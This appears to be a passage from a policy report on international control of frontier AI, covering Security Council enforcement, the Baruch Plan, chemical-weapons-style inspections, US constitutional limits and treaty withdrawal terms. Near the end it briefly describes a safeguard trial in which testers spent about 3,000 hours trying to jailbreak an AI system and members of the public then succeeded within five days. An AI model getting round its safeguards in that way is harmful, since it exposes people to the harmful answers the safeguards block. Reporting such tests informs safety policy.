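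The Council would then need a decision about that particular country. It made such a decision in 2006, when it imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test, and it later made the sanctions much tougher. North Korea still tested five more weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. MIRI cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can respond to a country that acquires dangerous technology, but the sanctions punished the country without stopping it from developing nuclear weapons.

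The United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI, could each veto any Chapter VII resolution against itself. The Charter makes a country abstain from some votes on disputes it is involved in, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member can also use its veto to protect a friendly country, so the runaway company would have reason to move to one. In practice, a Chapter VII rule could stop smaller countries from competing with an agency that the United States and China had already accepted, but it could not make either of them accept one.

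### The use of force

Scher and colleagues would let parties, as a last resort, sabotage an AI project by hacking it, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. These "protective actions" could target parties and non-parties alike. Except in emergencies, a government would first try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council. It would have to announce the purpose of its action and the conditions for ending it.

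The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might appear once something is built. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, it claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

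A treaty can't make such attacks lawful, because the UN Charter takes priority over other agreements. Members could perhaps consent in advance to having their own data centres disabled, but they can't consent on behalf of another country that hosts one. Supporters of the draft might answer that a government facing extinction won't worry much about Article 51, the Charter's rule on self-defence. They may be right, but a government that is mistaken about the danger could start a war by attacking a data centre that didn't threaten it.

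Military action would also be realistic only against fairly weak countries. Nobody could bomb data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia without risking a nuclear war. If the United States or China took over the runaway project itself, the other's strongest threat would be to start training again.

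## What states would have to give up

Most ways of stopping a rule-breaker also demand something from countries that follow the rules. Those countries would have to admit inspectors, close laboratories and sometimes carry out decisions they had voted against. Governments often resist such demands in the name of sovereignty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* quotes a definition of it as "complete autonomy and self-determination over its internal and external affairs", which no country fully has. An AI agency would affect three parts of sovereignty, and a country can lose one while keeping the others:

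- Consent: apart from customary law, a state has only the legal duties it has accepted.
- Control: a state makes and enforces the law on its own territory, including for companies there.
- Equality: no state has legal authority over another.

A country can join a treaty and remain sovereign. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying weapons to Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to foreign ships. Germany argued that the treaty could not take away its right to stay neutral. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923 and described the ability to make binding commitments as part of sovereignty. A government gives up more when it agrees to be bound by decisions that others will make later.

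| Route | Consent | Control | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Each state keeps it | Each state keeps it | Signatories are equal, but may put pressure on outsiders |
| Treaty | A state consents once, and later votes may bind it | Members admit inspectors and close some projects | Depends on the voting rules |
| National order | People abroad live with rules their governments never accepted | The issuing state keeps its own and may weaken that of others | One state decides |

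### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an exclusive AI developer is a plan for atomic energy that the United States presented in 1946. That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to consider how an international body might control atomic energy. The committee's consultants were led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric. In March they completed the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

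The consultants didn't believe inspectors alone could stop a country from secretly building a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and do all the dangerous work, while countries ran safer facilities under licence. The Authority would also do advanced research, because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a threat (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Its plants would be spread across many countries, so that no single country could seize most of them if the system broke down.

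President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains a better argument for a single developer than the plan for MAGIC does. If only the Authority may lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else doing it is in violation, and inspectors don't have to work out their intent. An exclusive AI developer would simplify inspections in the same way, although inspectors would still have to distinguish a training run from ordinary use of a model.

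*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch changed the report's proposals. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

Baruch also proposed a sequence of steps that favoured the United States. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The Americans would release more secrets after countries had ratified the treaty. They would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only when the controls and punishments were working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned about Soviet resources and then abandoned the process before giving up much itself.

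Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. The United States refused to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

In December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

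Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later wrote that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope of an agreement, and that both sides kept negotiating largely for propaganda.

### Which Soviet objections apply to AI

Negotiating an AI agency would revive the dispute over who must disclose first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both immediately. An AI agency would probably begin with a register of chips and data centres. China would then reveal how many restricted chips its companies had obtained, while the United States would still have the better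 models if the talks collapsed.

This problem is easier to solve than it was in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The two countries could declare their chips and halt their largest training runs on the same day. According to the United Nations record of a Security Council meeting in June 1948, the Soviet Union had eventually accepted something similar for atomic energy, agreeing that inspectors could start on uranium mines and nuclear fuel plants at the same time.

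At the same meeting, the Soviet delegate said that inspections were essential but had to respect the "sovereignty and independence" of states. A Western delegate later ridiculed this position in the General Assembly, asking, according to the United Nations record, how control could be essential if sovereignty "must in all circumstances remain inviolate". But the Soviet Union had reason to worry. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have told the Americans enough to reassure them without exposing the Soviet Union to attack. Inspectors in an AI data centre might similarly learn how a company designs its models or what the army uses them for.

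Reducing this problem for nuclear weapons took decades. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling, which let countries watch one another from a distance. Researchers have proposed devices that would record a data centre's traffic. These might do the same for AI, but only at sites inspectors already know about.

The veto probably matters less than Baruch thought. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. That would still be true of the United States and China. Removing the veto would mainly affect smaller countries that a great power wanted to protect.

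In some ways AI would be harder to hand over than nuclear technology. Governments already controlled the atomic projects of 1946, so they had no shareholders to buy out. Also, once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more weapons add little to its security, while nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

The Authority's power also depended on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s it was clear that uranium wasn't rare. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, therefore got a much smaller role and owns no mines. Advanced chips are scarce today, but better algorithms could weaken an agency that relies on controlling chips.

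### Decisions that bind a country that voted no

A government that joins a treaty can agree in advance to be bound by majority votes on some matters, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do when they speed up cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties, has a more cautious procedure for changing its lists of dangerous chemicals. If its Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change applies to everyone. Otherwise all the parties decide, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, after their use in an attack in Salisbury, England, the year before.

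Adding a nerve agent to a list of controlled chemicals costs the chemical industry almost nothing, but lowering the compute threshold for AI could end a company's main project. Governments would probably accept majority votes on the threshold more readily if the treaty limited how far it could fall in one year.

Governments might be even more reluctant to let experts decide when to end a halt in AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers giving this decision to a council of scientists, but expects governments to see that as a limit on their sovereignty. One government might worry mostly about unemployment and another about human extinction, and either might be more or less cautious than the council. The scientists could instead answer narrower technical questions. Governments could also keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as parties to the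 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do.

Governments accepted international nuclear inspections by treaty because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. This shows that they will give up some control if they are frightened enough, but fewer governments now feel that way about AI.

### How chemical weapons inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets foreign inspectors into private factories, and its organisation in The Hague routinely inspects chemical plants that members have declared. Members also had to declare every facility that had made chemical weapons and open it to inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the total as 97.

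Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only with 31 votes within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Under Scher and colleagues' draft for AI, a single council member could block an inspection. The chemical weapons rule takes more control away from the accused country, so it would be much better at catching a great power that cheats.

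Baker and colleagues note that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that the inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would request an inspection in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack. A government can therefore give up a good deal of legal control over its territory without other states making use of it.

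The procedure would also need changes for AI. The accused country can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site. Some chemicals leave traces for much longer than that, but a company can delete a model in minutes. Under an arrangement called managed access, the host may also cover sensitive equipment and log off computers to protect its secrets, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine those computers.

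Companies would object to giving inspectors more access. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. For AI, he suggests that inspectors might check only a random sample of chips for tampering with their remote monitoring.

Scher and colleagues ask for much more than this. Their draft agreement would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, partly so that other parties could disable them more easily if a country kept violating it. Complying would therefore also make a country easier to attack.

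### What the US Constitution allows

Inspectors normally enter private premises under national law. Australia's act on chemical inspections (Australian Government, 1994) covers warrants and managed access and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. The United States passed its own act in 1998. That act had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, because the Supreme Court has held that a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

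If an American company refuses an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government must get a warrant. For a challenge inspection it needs probable cause, the standard for a criminal search, so a foreign government's accusation might not be enough. The US law implementing the convention also lets a company claim damages from the US government if an inspector steals its secrets. A similar rule would answer one of the main objections to giving an AI agency's staff immunity.

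When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it kept some control that the treaty had asked countries to give up. US law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars chemical samples from leaving the country for testing. If Congress copied both rules for AI, the president could keep inspectors out of any data centre with military customers, and inspectors would have to examine records from other data centres in the United States.

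An agency that could give orders directly to American companies would raise harder constitutional problems. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and prescribes how the government appoints officers with significant federal authority. The agency's foreign staff would not be appointed that way. In 2006 an environmental group asked a federal appeals court to enforce a decision that parties to the Montreal Protocol had made about a pesticide. The court refused to treat the decision as American law, partly because the Constitution might not allow Congress to let an international body make American law.

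Congress can mostly avoid this problem by giving the power to an American official. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its own rules when parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up their timetable. A statute could likewise require the Commerce Department to adopt each new compute threshold. An American official would then sign the order to stop training, and the company could challenge it in an American court.

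Congress has occasionally gone further. Since 1989, trade agreements with Canada and later Mexico have allowed panels that include foreign members to review some American import duties, and the panels' decisions bind US officials. Opponents have argued that this is unconstitutional, but the courts have not struck the panels down. The panels deal with duties on particular products, however, and it is uncertain whether judges would allow a similar panel to have power over the whole AI industry.

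### When one country's order reaches everyone

A country that joins a treaty has at least agreed to the procedure by which others may outvote it, but another country's executive order can affect it without its consent. In June 2026, people in Canada and France lost access to Anthropic's best models because of a decision in which their governments had no say.

The US government probably doesn't violate other countries' sovereignty in the legal sense when it cuts off their access to chips or models. A state may regulate its own companies, and no general rule requires it to let them sell abroad. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American embargo on Nicaragua broke a treaty between the two countries but not the general rule against intervening in another country's affairs. A president can therefore usually cut off access unless a trade agreement prohibits it.

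International law is stricter when a government regulates what foreigners do abroad. The government needs a genuine link to their conduct, such as serious harm on its territory or a threat to its security. Any government can punish a few crimes, such as piracy, without such a link. The EU's AI Act relies on a link that is easier to establish, because it applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Even with a genuine link, a government cannot send its police into another country without permission.

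American chip controls rest on the more disputed claim that Washington may regulate foreign products made with American technology. In 1982 President Reagan used a similar argument to try to stop European companies from supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments called this illegal, and Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts. Reagan gave in after five months. But in 2020, TSMC stopped making chips for the Chinese company Huawei when American rules required it to. In October 2025 China announced comparable controls on foreign products containing its rare earths, but suspended them a month later.

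A US president might argue that American law should apply to anyone who trains a superintelligence, anywhere, because doing so threatens American security. Other governments could use the same argument to apply their own laws to companies in California.

### Why voluntary agreements cost so little

A government that signs a voluntary agreement keeps all three parts of its sovereignty. France signed the Paris Declaration and can still let Mistral train any model it likes. Because France remains free to do this, its signature gives other governments little reason to restrict their own companies.

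In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, Martin and Kelly argue that binding duties are harder to agree on when they threaten bigger interests, when the risk is uncertain and when violations are hard to detect. Controlling frontier AI has all three problems. They still think a binding agreement is feasible if it covers only the most advanced models, because most AI companies would then be unaffected. But the affected companies would include some of the most valuable in the world.

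Supporters of voluntary agreements can reply that countries may need only reassurance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, argues that governments, like companies, are in an assurance game and would slow down if they trusted one another. They would need a way to verify the slowdown and a witness every side believed.

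In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang don't think this would reassure a rival government, since the companies choose the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. Inspectors whom both China and the United States trusted would probably need the right to enter data centres in both countries, which would require each government to give up some control over its territory.

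### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they would seem to give up very little by accepting an exclusive developer. They also have little influence over whether anyone creates one. No law Kenya passes could stop OpenAI from training a dangerous model in the United States.

Supporters argue that pooled control would give such countries back some of their sovereignty. The euro did something similar for the Netherlands. The Dutch central bank had tied its currency to the German mark, so it normally had to follow when Germany changed interest rates. In 1999 the Netherlands gave up control of its rates and got a vote at the European Central Bank, which sets rates for Germany too. If Kenya gave up its right to train frontier models, it could gain a vote on what American and Chinese developers were allowed to do.

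How much Kenya gained would depend on the voting rules. Its vote would rarely matter in a project where the United States had 52%. The chemical weapons organisation is a fairer model. It divides its Executive Council's seats among five regions and reserves some for the countries with the largest chemical industries. An AI agency could reserve seats for countries with many chips and still leave most of the council to others. The United States would probably not accept this arrangement without a veto.

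Kenya would also give up more than it appears to today, because the agency would keep lowering its compute threshold as algorithms improved. In time, the ban would cover training that a university in Nairobi could afford.

The UN currently offers these countries help rather than control. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a global dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries develop their own skills. Neither would give Kenya a say in what the leading companies build.

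Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to set the pace of frontier development. The assembly would represent people instead of states. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 42 Americans and more than 170 Indians. But it could not stop an American training run unless the US government had agreed to carry out the assembly's decisions.

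## How fast each route works and how easily it can be undone

An American promise to carry out an assembly's decisions, or an agency's, would be worth little to other countries if the next president could drop it in a day. It would also be worth little if it took effect only after somebody had trained the model they were worried about. Governments can issue an order or sign a declaration within days or weeks, while the treaties behind comparable organisations took anywhere from one year to about 24 just to reach signature:

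| Body or measure | Starting point | Signature or issue | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Louis de Broglie's proposal, December 1949 | July 1953, after 3½ years | September 1954, after almost 5 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | President Eisenhower's UN speech, December 1953 | October 1956, after almost 3 years | July 1957, after 3½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Disarmament talks in Geneva, 1968 | January 1993, after about 24 years | April 1997, after about 29 years |
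| ITER | Reagan–Gorbachev summit, November 1985 | November 2006, after 21 years | October 2007, after almost 22 years |
| WAICO | China's proposal, July 2025 | July 2026, after almost 1 year | Not by mid-November 2026 |
| Paris Declaration | Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026, after 47 days | Creates no legal duty |
| US controls on Anthropic's models | Release of the models, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026, after 3 days | The same day |

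The starting points are a little arbitrary, since diplomats had presumably begun drafting the Paris Declaration before the Security Council met.

Treaties that require less of their members tend to be faster to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly offered help with nuclear power, and no country had to give up a weapon to join. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their weapons and let inspectors into private factories, and the treaty took more than four years to get 65 ratifications and take effect. ITER's members had to contribute money and parts, which should have been easier. But the United States left the project in 1998 and returned in 2003, and Europe and Japan then argued until mid-2005 about who would host the reactor.

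WAICO's founders had no such argument. China provisionally placed the headquarters in Shanghai when it proposed the organization, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), and the final agreement puts it there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

China then ratified in less than four months. A commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily presents this speed as proof that China understands AI governance cannot wait. China took longer, just over two years, to ratify a treaty protecting marine life on the high seas. The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025) reports that China had taken part in all 19 years of talks on that treaty and signed it on the first day.

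Even WAICO, which took almost twelve months to get from proposal to signature, moved slowly compared with recent progress in AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, although people could solve every environment in it. In November, eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

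A compute threshold could also be out of date before its treaty took effect. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall about fiftyfold in the time it took to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency. The threefold estimate may now be too low. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculates that the error OpenAI's base models make in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computation may explain some of this speedup, but probably not all.

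### How declarations and orders end

A government can stop following a declaration without repealing it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, as did the EU. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the American and British governments declined to sign the final statement. Neither government renounced the Bletchley Declaration.

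Even a detailed voluntary agreement with good inspections can end overnight. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the deal's limits, but President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving, and he did not have to wait out a notice period. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later.

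Executive orders are just as easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Courts can act even faster. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted less than two months before the Supreme Court struck it down.

Assets built under an executive order may outlast the order. If a new president revoked the order behind a joint AI project, the US government would keep the data centres and the model weights, while the foreign partners would lose their part in the project.

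### Leaving a treaty

A state has fewer ways to leave a treaty. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave on the terms of the treaty itself, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty says nothing about leaving, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. For example, North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN still counts North Korea as a party.

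A government might argue instead that circumstances have changed fundamentally. Under Article 62, this argument succeeds only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely such change would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. But negotiators would surely have discussed that danger, so a court might find that the parties had foreseen it.

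The International Court of Justice has been strict about this. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited the fall of communism and new knowledge about environmental damage, among other reasons.

An exit clause can itself cause disputes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. Some countries, including the United States, still regard North Korea as bound by the treaty and in violation of it.

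The United States has mostly followed the exit procedures in its recent withdrawals. In January 2025 Trump ordered it out of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the United States paid what it owed for that year. The country left with dues unpaid. Its withdrawal from UNESCO is due to take effect at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change.

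Trump did not ask Congress first. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide the question when President Carter ended a defence pact with Taiwan. In practice, a president may be able to withdraw without Congress from a treaty that 67 senators had to approve.

Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw the United States from the agency. Since December 2023, a statute has barred the president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A law approving an AI agency could include the same rule, although no court has tested the NATO statute. A separate statute banning large training runs would give more protection, because it would normally stay in force after a president withdrew the country from the agency.

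### Finke's plan for ending a halt

A treaty that halts AI development also needs a way to end when it has succeeded. Finke examined nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None includes a goal that would end the treaty once the parties reached it. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke therefore compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on training. The most important criterion is accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks the actual danger. Preserving sovereignty comes next, followed by verifiability and then precedent. These are some of the ratings:

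| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Safety research and society's preparedness have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI systems in use cause no incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |

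A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race. Preparedness is closest to what governments care about, but it is much harder to define. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none got past its safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Governments that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have lifted a treaty's limits too early.

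Scher and colleagues also list the condition in the last row, but governments might never meet it, because the project could become powerful compared with any one of them. If the treaty also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force for everyone by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year treaty that limits AI training immediately. During those five years, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would then have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The plan resembles the ozone treaties, but it postpones only the rules for lifting the restrictions, whereas the ozone negotiators postponed the restrictions themselves.

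The treaty is most vulnerable if the parties can't agree on anything, even an extension. If it then lapses, a government that wants to resume training only has to reject every proposal and wait. If it continues by default, the most cautious government can use the same tactic to keep the limits on training in place. Negotiators would probably fight harder over the clause that sets this default than over the length of the term.

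### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a party leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on a hypothetical emergency in which a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties would need to be out of the treaty in time to stay ahead.

The required computing power is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and Finke uses the shorter time. A gigawatt can power very roughly a million H100 chips. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, which would add little to the construction time.

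Four months' notice is short for a treaty, but not extremely short. Roughly 24 of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010 had shorter notice periods. The START treaty on nuclear missiles required six months.

The calculation assumes that the parties notice the construction on the first day. If they discovered it halfway through, the outsider would finish two months before they were free to respond. Good chip monitoring would give them earlier warning and allow a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

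### Whether leaving should be easy

An easy exit makes joining less risky. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is may accept a strict limit if it can later change its mind, and one that feels unable to leave may cheat instead. But when leaving is easy, each member has to plan for the others to leave. If the United States could resume frontier training after four months, China would have reason to keep its researchers together and its chips ready, which would make it easier for China to leave too.

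A country's withdrawal from one agreement can also end another. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear missiles.

Easy exit is a greater risk for an agency that develops AI jointly than for a treaty that only sets limits. The member that hosts the computers could wait for a breakthrough, give notice and keep the model. ITER's agreement addresses a milder form of this problem. No member could leave in the first ten years, and the host, the European Union, has no right to withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. An AI agency could adopt these rules and also end a departing member's access to the weights, though this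 would have little effect on a government that had already copied them.

Exit terms could also differ between duties. A member might be able to leave the joint laboratory on a few months' notice but stay bound by inspections for several years, so that other members could check whether it had started training.

### Acting before ratification

States can make a treaty's duties binding before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets them apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Syria provisionally applied the Chemical Weapons Convention when it joined on 14 September 2013. The convention would normally have applied to Syria only a month later, but inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Despite this quick start, inspectors later concluded that Syria's declarations were incomplete.

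A state can incur large liabilities under a treaty that it applies only provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company the Russian authorities had broken up. The Dutch courts upheld the award in a final ruling in 2025, but Russia has refused to pay.

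The disadvantage of provisional application is that a state can normally end it by announcing that it will not become a party to the treaty. An AI treaty would need to require notice for this as well. The Energy Charter Treaty requires 60 days' notice and protects existing investments for another 20 years.

Founders can also sign a smaller interim agreement, as Intelsat's founders did. Eleven European governments set up a provisional council for CERN in February 1952. The council chose Geneva as the site, and workers broke ground there in May 1954, four months before the final treaty took effect. An interim AI council could hire inspectors and choose sites for data centres while parliaments debated ratification.

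New organisations can include countries from the start even if their parliaments are slow to ratify. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, which created a Seoul-based body that advises developing countries, let states that had signed but not ratified it vote at the first session of the body's assembly. A similar rule would stop the first few countries to ratify an AI treaty from setting the agency's budget and procedures alone.

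Provisional application does not remove the need for national laws. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the mid-1990s. It cut tariffs greatly, but governments had to follow much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed.
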